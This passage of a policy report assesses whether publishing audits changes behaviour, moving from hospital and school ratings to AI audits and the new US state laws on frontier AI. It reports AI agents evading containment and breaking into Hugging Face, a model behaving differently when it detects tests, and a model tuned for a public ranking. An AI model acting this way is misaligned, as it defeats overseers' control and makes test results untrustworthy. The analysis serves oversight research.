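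Fung and colleagues can also account for the Wisconsin case, because they allow for organisations that act before users do. This makes the action cycle more realistic but harder to disprove, since it fits a hospital that improves whether or not it has lost patients.

Repeating a report helps only if people can compare it with the last one. Dixon and Hood (2016), in *Ranking Academic Research Performance*, examined the rankings Britain uses to allocate university research funding. They argue that the measures must distinguish between institutions, and that the basis of assessment must be stable enough to show change over time. The transparency index for AI developers fell short of the second condition in 2025, when most of its items changed.

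### What a wider review found

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on disclosure in health care, education and finance. It found that people respond mainly when a rating contradicts what they already believed. In New York, for example, highly ranked heart hospitals did not gain much business overall, but market share did change for hospitals whose ranking differed from their earlier reputation. Even useful information may change few decisions. When the US government published ratings of health insurance plans, only 0.7 percent of its retired employees chose a different plan as a result.

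Organisations also need room to improve. A scheme that rated India's largest pulp and paper plants reduced pollution at the dirty plants but not at the cleaner ones. Similarly, ending league tables in Wales affected weak schools more than strong ones.

Hanushek and Raymond (2005), one of the studies in the review, used pupils' results from 42 American states between 1993 and 2002. Laws that held schools accountable raised reading and maths scores, but publishing school report cards had no effect. Dranove and Jin conclude that schools improved because of the consequences they faced rather than the publicity.

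This seems to conflict with the evidence from Wales. One possible explanation is that publicity in England could lead a school with poor results to lose pupils and funding. But neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different exams in different school systems.

Dranove and Jin also suggest that reports on hospitals may work better than reports on surgeons. A hospital has more cases than a single surgeon, and it can give the hardest ones to its best surgeons, who might avoid them if their own results were public. They found no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its costs.

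### A single checklist

These lists overlap a good deal. Together with the evidence on gaming, luck and risk avoidance, they suggest seven conditions. Hibbard's requirement that people see and understand the results comes under "someone able to act", because people can't act on results they haven't seen.

| Condition | New York heart surgery reports | Five-Star nursing home ratings | England's school tables | OSHA press releases | Toxics Release Inventory |
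|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid measure | Partly: deaths matter, but only surgical patients count | Partly: inspection stars show a home's rank in its state, not its absolute quality | Partly: exam results also reflect pupils' backgrounds | Yes: they describe specific breaches of safety rules | No: it counts pounds, not danger |
| Data the rated body cannot alter | Partly: hospitals record how ill patients are | Mostly no: homes report their own falls and pressure sores | Mostly yes: outsiders mark the exams, but schools choose courses | Yes: inspectors find the breaches | No: plants estimate their own releases |
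| Enough cases | Partly: enough at most hospitals, too few for many surgeons | Partly: staffing covers every day, inspections only a few visits | Yes: a full year group gives a reliable score | Not needed: one serious case is enough | Not needed: the figure is a total, not a rate |
| Someone able to act | Partly: few patients used them, but some cardiologists did | Yes: families can often compare homes | Partly: parents can choose, but good schools fill up | Yes: workers can put pressure on employers | Partly: residents have little choice, but regulators can set targets |
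| Organisation able to improve | Yes: hospitals can change procedures or surgeons | Partly: some homes cannot afford more nurses | Yes: weak schools had the most room to improve | Yes: employers can follow the rules | Partly: some chemicals have no safer substitute |
| Repeated cycle | Yes: regular reports | Yes, though the formula keeps changing | Yes: yearly tables | Partly: any employer could be next | Yes: yearly, but published late |
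| Little scope to avoid hard cases | No: surgeons can refuse patients | Partly: homes can turn down very ill people | Partly: weak pupils may leave before exams | Yes: there are no cases to refuse | No: plants can switch to unlisted chemicals |
| **Result** | Deaths fell, but publicity's share is unknown | Ratings rose, but the effect on care is unclear | Results rose faster than in Wales | Other workplaces became safer | Releases fell, but the cause is disputed |

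### Which conditions separate success from failure?

Organisations reacted in some way to all five schemes in the table, so comparing them cannot show what it takes to get a reaction. Schemes that achieved little, such as the closure notices, Scotland's death rates and England's ambulance figures before the star ratings, are more informative. Their results came too late, were hard to understand or did not make failure obvious.

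The table is more useful for judging when a reaction is likely to be a real improvement. The evidence that publicity helped is strongest for the school tables and the press releases, where outsiders produced most of the data and organisations had fairly few ways to avoid hard cases. In the other three schemes, the rated organisations supplied some of the most important figures themselves.

Exams are safe from tampering only if schools cannot get at the answers. In Chicago, according to a study that Dranove and Jin cite, teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating became more common after a 1996 policy held schools accountable for low scores.

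Self-reported data make success harder to achieve and to prove. Nursing homes may have become much better since 2008 without anyone being able to show it. Outside data do not guarantee success, since inspectors in Los Angeles apparently began to round up restaurants' scores. Improvement is also possible without fully independent data. Wisconsin's ratings depended partly on how hospitals coded their patients, but most of the low-scoring hospitals still seem to have improved their care.

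Whether publication leads to improvement seems to depend on whether somebody can put pressure on the organisation. Consumer choice is a poor guide. Families looking for a nursing home can often compare several, yet the benefits of Five-Star ratings are uncertain, while OSHA's press releases worked without any customers having to switch. The number of cases matters mainly when the published result is a rate or an average.

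The validity of a published measure affects what organisations improve more than whether they respond. Factories had a reason to cut the pounds of toxic chemicals they reported releasing, even though weight is a poor guide to danger.

### Why such lists need caution

A list of conditions is easy to fit to cases whose results are already known. Fung and colleagues used the same body of research to rate how well each policy was embedded and to judge its effectiveness. Their ratings also don't explain some of their judgments. They gave the policies for disclosing toxic releases and heart surgery results identical ratings for embedding on both sides, and only slightly different ones for other obstacles, but judged the first policy moderately effective and the second ineffective.

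The merged checklist has the same weakness, because it was drawn from the cases in the table. It also has more conditions than cases. If coin tosses decided which schemes met which of the seven conditions, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one condition would be met by both the school tables and the press releases but by none of the other three schemes. A proper test would score a new scheme before anyone knows its results. England's hospital rankings and Ofsted's report cards are recent enough to test this way.

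### Does disclosure take the place of stronger rules?

Some critics would object to disclosure even if it met all seven conditions. They worry that a government can publish information about a hazard and appear to have dealt with it without ever limiting it. Fung and colleagues write that organisations may support disclosure to ward off stricter regulation, and they recommend designing disclosure policies with such benefits in mind so that the policies last. The support that sustains a disclosure law could therefore also help to prevent a stronger law from passing.

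Fung and colleagues regard disclosure as a complement to other regulation, suitable only where it is acceptable for some people to be better protected than others. For example, Congress banned leaded petrol rather than requiring petrol stations to label it and letting drivers choose, because lead can damage children's brains and labels would have left some communities more exposed than others.

Disclosure can also lead to stronger rules. A 2000 law required the US government to publish cars' rollover risk, and Dranove and Jin credit it with encouraging a 2005 law on minimum standards. Some states used the Toxics Release Inventory to set targets for cutting pollution. It is hard to say whether disclosure replaces regulation more often than it leads to it, since nobody can observe the law a government would otherwise have passed.

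The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have attacked mandatory disclosure in general as a failure. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to them, argues that how to judge a disclosure's success should depend on whether its aims are static or dynamic. Roughly, a static disclosure is meant to help people choose among existing products, while a dynamic one is meant to improve the products. Evidence that hardly anyone reads a report is much more damaging to the first aim than to the second, as the Wisconsin hospitals showed.

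## What has publishing audits of AI systems changed so far?

AI audits have been published for a much shorter time than hospital or school results. The clearest improvement to follow their publication was in software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

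Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers made their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and skin type. The three products misclassified 6 to 12 percent of all faces. Each misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between 21 and 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

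The companies supplied none of the data and could not easily opt out, since any customer could upload photographs. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm, and Microsoft's product did best, but others could repeat the test to check the result.

### Named companies and unnamed ones

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a small company, Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered.

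| Darker-skinned women misclassified | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

Microsoft's product went from about 56 mistakes to about four on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the photographs. The three companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

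There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so a difference-in-differences comparison is impossible, and the whole industry might have been improving. But if Amazon's error rate had fallen by 17.7 points, as IBM's did, it would have started at 49 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Amazon therefore probably improved less than any of the named companies. Kairos is a less useful comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

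It is harder to tell whether the companies would have released new versions without the publicity. The researchers sent them the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017, and the *New York Times* named them on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Those days seem to run from the private notice, which would put IBM's release two weeks after the newspaper article. IBM had probably started work before the article appeared, though it also knew that publication was coming. With New York's heart surgery reports, too, private feedback and publicity came at almost the same time.

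### A cheap fix on one test

Microsoft and IBM attributed their improvement largely to better training data, the photographs from which the software learns. Collecting more varied photographs is easy compared with reorganising a hospital ward, so the case is weak evidence of how companies respond when a fix is difficult. The companies did not have the researchers' set of photographs, but *Gender Shades* explained how to assemble it, so they could have tuned their products to very similar photographs without doing as well on others.

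IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence. A reader who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the company had almost solved the problem.

Guessing someone's sex is also less dangerous than another use of this technology. Police use related software to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 such programs. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The companies' improvement at guessing sex had not solved the wider problem, though these results don't show that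 they neglected matching to achieve it.

As part of the fix, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photos on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the people pictured had not agreed to this use.

Much larger changes came later. Civil liberties groups and members of Congress cited the audit in letters to companies and regulators, and several American cities, including San Francisco, restricted or banned facial recognition. In June 2020, during nationwide protests about racism and policing, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law on its use. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but the protests better explain why three companies acted in the same month, more than two years after the audit was published.

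### When employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City tried to make audits of AI routine with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

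The main published figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a company's software recommends 20% of men and 14% of women, the impact ratio for women is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law requires employers only to publish the ratio, not to improve it.

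In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these audits as a job applicant might. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software. The law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose recruiters look at the software's scores before deciding can argue that the law doesn't apply. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this discretion as one reason for the low numbers.

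Employers with bad results have the most to gain from deciding that they are exempt, because a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue. Applicants cannot assume that an employer that publishes no audit is hiding a poor result, because it may not use hiring software at all.

Employers also have some control over what the audit measures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they may leave out some of their historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as they disclose the choice. In the earlier example, the software might have recommended 20 percent of men in each of two years, but 10 percent of women in the first year and 18 percent in the second. Leaving out the first year would raise the ratio from 0.7 to 0.9.

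Even if the audits were honest, applicants' choices would put little pressure on employers. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same project, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. Most of the pressure would have to come from the city.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller said in an announcement, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that officials had trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed nothing. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law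 144 statistics*.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They write for a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better inspections might lead to more published audits, but it is still unknown whether the law has made hiring software fairer. Finding out would require testing the same software before and after its audit is published, as in the face analysis study.

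### Tests of the most capable models

The leading AI developers now publish a system card with most major releases, which reports the tests they ran on the model and the safeguards they added. Outside testers often contribute, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines the most capable models for severe risks. But much of the improvement that testers prompt happens before anything is published. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had privately sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of those weaknesses.

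The institute has published findings both with and without the developers' names. It identified Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a joint report with its American counterpart in November 2024. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described results across models without naming the developers. Such a report can show a government how fast the technology is changing, but it doesn't embarrass any particular developer. Researchers would need the institute's private records to compare how quickly developers fixed weaknesses after each kind of report.

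### Late documents

Public criticism can force a developer to publish a document without forcing any change to the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document much like a system card. In 2023, it had promised the US government that it would report on the capabilities and limitations of significant new models. After complaints, Google published a card about three weeks later, but critics said it gave too little detail on safety. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a similar international commitment.

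Google said that the first release was experimental and that fuller documentation would follow, so it might have published the model card without the complaints, though perhaps later. By the time Google published the card, people had been using the model for three weeks, and there is no sign that the criticism led Google to make it safer. Similarly, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 and published one in August, after criticism from researchers at rival developers.

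A card published after a model's release cannot help anyone decide whether to release the model, but it still has some use. Critics can compare it with the developer's promises, and a company that expects to publish its test results has a reason to run the tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and an internal research model was mainly responsible.

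| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run, which it had put on hold |
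| Early September | A US senator opens an inquiry into the breach |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive says it will do the same |

The dates of the training halt come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and from Axios, which also reported the Senate inquiry. The news agency ANI reported the promises about evaluators.

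OpenAI announced the pause eight days before the August reports came out, so it cannot have been a reaction to what people read in them. The incident gave OpenAI good reason to stop, since its controls had failed, but OpenAI may also have wanted to show that it had acted before the details became public. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to know how developers respond to similar failures that stay secret, and outsiders rarely hear of those.

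Hugging Face's first notice may have mattered more than the long reports. It came four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably to blame, and may have helped it do so. If it did, publication helped by passing on information, without needing to shame anyone.

The promises about evaluators came after the reports, but Anthropic made its promise as part of a broader appeal to slow AI development, so the reports may have had little influence on it. Promising to admit evaluators also doesn't by itself make a model safer.

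### How much the outside investigators could see

The outside report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents behaved as they did.

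OpenAI could remove information from the report before publication. The investigators wrote that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but that is better than having only the developer's word, as with an ordinary system card. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some facts were missing even with both reports.

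METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. A more thorough investigation would also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

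All this would take time, so there is also a case for a narrower first investigation that gives the public the basic facts sooner. The August reports came out 41 days after Hugging Face's notice and two days before OpenAI started the training run it had put on hold, so outsiders had little time to object.

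## Would publishing frontier AI safety assessments make developers safer?

A frontier AI safety assessment evaluates or audits one of the most capable AI models, or its developer's controls, for severe risks. Until recently, developers decided what to publish about these assessments and when, so Google and xAI could release models weeks before their model cards. California has required developers to publish summaries since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Nobody has yet measured how these laws affect safety, so any answer is a prediction based on how publication has worked elsewhere and what the new rules make public.

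### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

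When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved. It can publish these in a system card and keep the full assessments private. It may also remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

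New York's law is nearly identical. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act in 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require the same frameworks and reports. The version enacted in December 2025 also required a yearly independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 rewrite dropped this requirement.

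Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, they must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

| Rule | What the public sees | What goes to officials or directors | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
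| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for released models | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Same, plus the redacted audit | Yearly from 2028 |
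| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | A register of auditors | Accredited auditors' yearly reports on their methods and funding | Voluntary, with rules on who may do it |
| EU Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| White House Accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Nothing required | Auditors' reports, to a committee of the company's board | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

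Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, the auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer that writes an undemanding safety framework and follows it fully could therefore pass.

Under all three state laws, the public also has no right to see a developer's summary of the risks from using its models internally, which the developer normally sends to officials every three months. The California bill originally made these assessments public, but legislators changed this before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so the public might have learned nothing about that model beforehand from a law like this.

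The break-in might not have been a reportable "critical safety incident". All but one of the categories in SB 53 require death, injury or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's governor has since asked experts whether to extend incident reporting to cover loss of control more broadly.

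The White House Accord does not require companies to publish anything. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies declared that these measures would give the public confidence in their technology, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. But a legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the Accord neither requires audit reports to be published nor specifies who counts as an independent auditor. Reuters reports that the companies aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review company compliance.

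### Who would act on the results?

Publication has worked best when somebody could put pressure on the organisation. Businesses are the customers most likely to read the reports, but they mainly care about dangers to themselves. A bank has reason to avoid a model that an attacker could turn against it by hiding instructions in an email. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less useful to terrorists, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The selection pathway should therefore do more to improve everyday security than to reduce catastrophic risk.

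Some customers and investors might also treat a bad safety result as a recommendation, which diners don't do with a poor hygiene grade. A test that finds a model dangerously good at hacking suggests that it is good at programming too.

Governments could do more, because they can turn a published finding into an order or a fine. At oil refineries, publishing data on toxic releases seems to have done little unless the state also set targets. Under the new AI laws, attorneys general can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the full rules cover. When New York rewrote its act, it cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A developer can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within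 30 days.

Insurers and investors may take some interest in audits. California's SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, so a good audit could reduce what an insurer expects to pay. A second legal analysis on Mondaq advises investors to ask about audits before funding an AI company. But insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any claims for catastrophic harm from AI. There is also only weak evidence that investors made factories cut their toxic releases.

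Staff may matter more than any of these groups except governments. Employers seem to have responded to OSHA's press releases because they feared how their workers would react, and AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. A researcher who reads that their employer has ignored an auditor can leave for a rival, although nobody has shown that published assessments lead researchers to do so.

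### Can developers fix what testers find?

The UK AI Security Institute reported weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, and OpenAI has fixed some of them. A developer can also usually close a hole in a test environment or restrict who can use a model. These problems are like the breaches in OSHA's press releases, where the employer knew what to do but had not done it.

Other problems have no reliable fix. A model might behave well in every test and badly in some situation that the testers never thought of, and no known method rules this out. A developer that suspects such a problem can delay the model, limit its use or release it anyway. Delay may lose customers to a competitor, and public embarrassment doesn't give the developer a way to fix the model.

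### Plenty of tests but few developers

Hospitals cannot operate on extra patients just to make their death rates more reliable, but a tester can run an AI model thousands of times. This matters because dangerous behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model breaks out of its permitted limits in one task out of every 1,000, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is:

P(no failure) = 0.999ⁿ

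The testers have a 74 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong in 300 runs and a 5 percent chance in 3,000. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will break out about 1,000 times a day.

A published report of "no failures" therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n runs rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 ÷ n. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 failures a day in the same example. Even 3,000 runs of one scenario are weak evidence about a different scenario.

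More tests cannot make up for the small number of AI developers and disasters. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, and AI catastrophes are too rare to compare the observed and expected number at each company, as New York does with deaths after bypass surgery. Assessors have to measure something frequent enough to count, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and hope that it predicts catastrophes.

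Repeated publication could still help, since developers release new models every few months. But the tests will probably change as models get better at them, which would make it hard to see whether a developer is improving. Keeping a core set of tests the same for several years would help, if those tests didn't become too easy.

### How the old evasions could work in AI

Every kind of evasion found in earlier schemes has a possible counterpart in AI. The table separates what researchers or companies have documented about these counterparts from what remains conjecture.

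| Problem | Earlier example | Form it could take in AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hard cases | Surgeons turned away very ill patients | Running fewer tests or narrowing their scope | Conjectured as a response to publication |
| Self-reported data | Nursing homes left out serious falls | Developers test their own models and summarise the results | Self-testing documented; hiding severe risks conjectured |
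| Neglect of unpublished quality | Nursing homes received more citations for quality of life | Training a model to pass the published tests | Documented for a chatbot ranking; conjectured for severe risks |
| Misclassification | Average hospitals with bad luck looked dangerous | Different methods give the same model very different scores | Documented |
| Behaving well for the inspector | Nursing homes improved briefly for inspections | The model itself behaves differently when tested | Documented in tests; hiding a severe danger this way is conjectured |

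The new laws leave developers considerable room to avoid difficult tests. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, so a developer that drops a test from the framework has no result to summarise. A developer must also issue a new report when it has "substantially modified" a model, but its own framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial. Nobody has shown that a developer skipped a test to avoid publishing a bad result. This would be hard to show, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record, whereas a patient whom a surgeon refuses still appears in hospital records.

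A company can report flattering results about itself without lying. IBM, for example, left its face analysis software's less confident answers out of its own test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so it would probably be hard to punish a developer for choosing an optimistic method.

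Independent testing could reduce this problem. The Paypers reports that New York has launched a $55 million centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. If the centre can choose its own tests and gets enough access, its results could be used to check developers' own reports, as hospital records were used to check nursing homes' reports of falls.

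Meta has already tuned a model for a public ranking, LMArena, in which users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in April 2025 differed from the one it released, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The case shows that a published score can belong to a different product from the one people use. Because the ranking measured what users liked, the case isn't evidence that developers tune models for tests of severe risk.

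Measurements can be unstable even when everyone is honest. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three widely different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the figures were not robust. If a regulator had set a safety limit between the lowest and highest values, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the method. Although data on more patients reduces the uncertainty in hospital results, more runs of the model would not settle which method is right.

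### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes generated text saying it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to detecting tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. So part of its good behaviour may have depended on detecting that it was in a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent for AI models that recognise when they are being tested. The cars carried software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. But engineers had installed that software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, and nobody can yet determine why a model behaves as it does as reliably as a programmer can read code.

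Publication could make this worse if developers trained their models on published test scenarios, since the models might learn to recognize tests. Unpublished scenarios and records of ordinary use would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, though neither method is foolproof. It is also unclear whether any existing model would conceal a dangerous ability throughout a careful assessment.

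### The case for publishing everything

If developers published their assessments in full, outsiders could check the methods, notice what was missing, and repeat the tests, as they did with *Gender Shades*. Wisconsin's low-scoring hospitals also responded far more to public reports than to private ones.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, however. A full explanation of how a model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attempt. The public needs to know that the safeguards failed and whether the developer has fixed them, but not the details of how they failed.

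Protecting trade secrets is a more doubtful reason not to publish assessments. A developer can say how many times it ran a test, who chose the test and whether the model passed without revealing how it built the model. Martinez argues that SB 53 could expose developers' secrets and put them in breach of confidentiality agreements with companies whose technology they license, partly because the right to redact covers only published documents. This objection has some merit for details of training methods.

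### The case for confidential reports

Confidential reports let an evaluator give a regulator or a board details that would be dangerous to publish. Ontario's private reports to hospitals and the UK AI Security Institute's reports to OpenAI suggest that confidential reporting can also improve performance without public shaming.

The weakness is that outsiders can't tell whether the recipient does anything. New York City officials missed possible breaches of the hiring-software law, and the public learned how many only because somebody audited the officials. There is more reason to doubt a board committee, because its members may want the company to release a profitable model. According to the first analysis on Mondaq, the Accord does not specify what a committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

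Confidentiality can also favour companies already close to the government. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller developers' objections to unpublished federal rules on frontier AI. A developer cannot easily prepare for a test, or complain that it is unfair, without knowing what it contains.

### The case for tiers

Under tiered disclosure, the public gets the main findings, officials get the full report and approved evaluators get access to the model. The state laws already work roughly like this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends California's version as a way to let companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims.

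According to the Carnegie report, California hopes disclosure under SB 53 will produce evidence about AI's risks that later laws can use. Most schemes that publish hospital or school results have a different aim. By California's standard, SB 53 could succeed even if no developer became safer in response. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the disclosures. This does not discredit their arguments, but it shows how few experts are independent of the companies and agencies involved.

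Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". The refinery evidence supports this, as does the behavior of leading developers, who weakened their promises to pause while outsiders were publishing grades for them. This is a reason to add stronger rules, but it is no reason to keep the findings secret.

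Tiered disclosure raises a harder question of who decides what belongs in each tier. Under the new state laws, developers make the redactions, even though the findings could embarrass them. The May 2026 text of the Illinois bill gave even state officials a right only to a redacted copy of the audit, and Levi and colleagues likewise describe the enacted law as sending officials the redacted version. A regulator that can't see what a developer removed can't judge whether there was a good reason to remove it. New York's December 2025 version did give officials access to developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

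### Could publication make things worse?

A published audit may reassure people more than it should. Readers could take "substantially complied" to mean that a model is safe, when the auditor only checked that the company followed its own procedures. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that auditors will be careful because one fraud can destroy them, as the Enron scandal destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. But Andersen had the same reason to be careful and still approved Enron's accounts.

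Rules on auditor independence should help a little. From 2029, California will bar auditors from checking their own earlier work. In Illinois, under the May text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor there, so an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports might get less work. A regulator could remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors and charging developers for them.

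Publication may also make employees less candid. An engineer might tell an evaluator about a dangerous shortcut if only a few people will read the report, but not if it could end up in a newspaper. In October 2026 CNBC reported on disputed dismissals at OpenAI. Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs may become more careful about what they tell outsiders. But fear of dismissal would also discourage them from speaking to a confidential evaluator, so the case does not show that publishing assessments reduces candor.

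California and Illinois protect some employees who report dangers, but Morrison Foerster notes that New York's RAISE Act does not. California's protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. One way to protect candour is to publish an evaluator's findings while keeping the interviews confidential.

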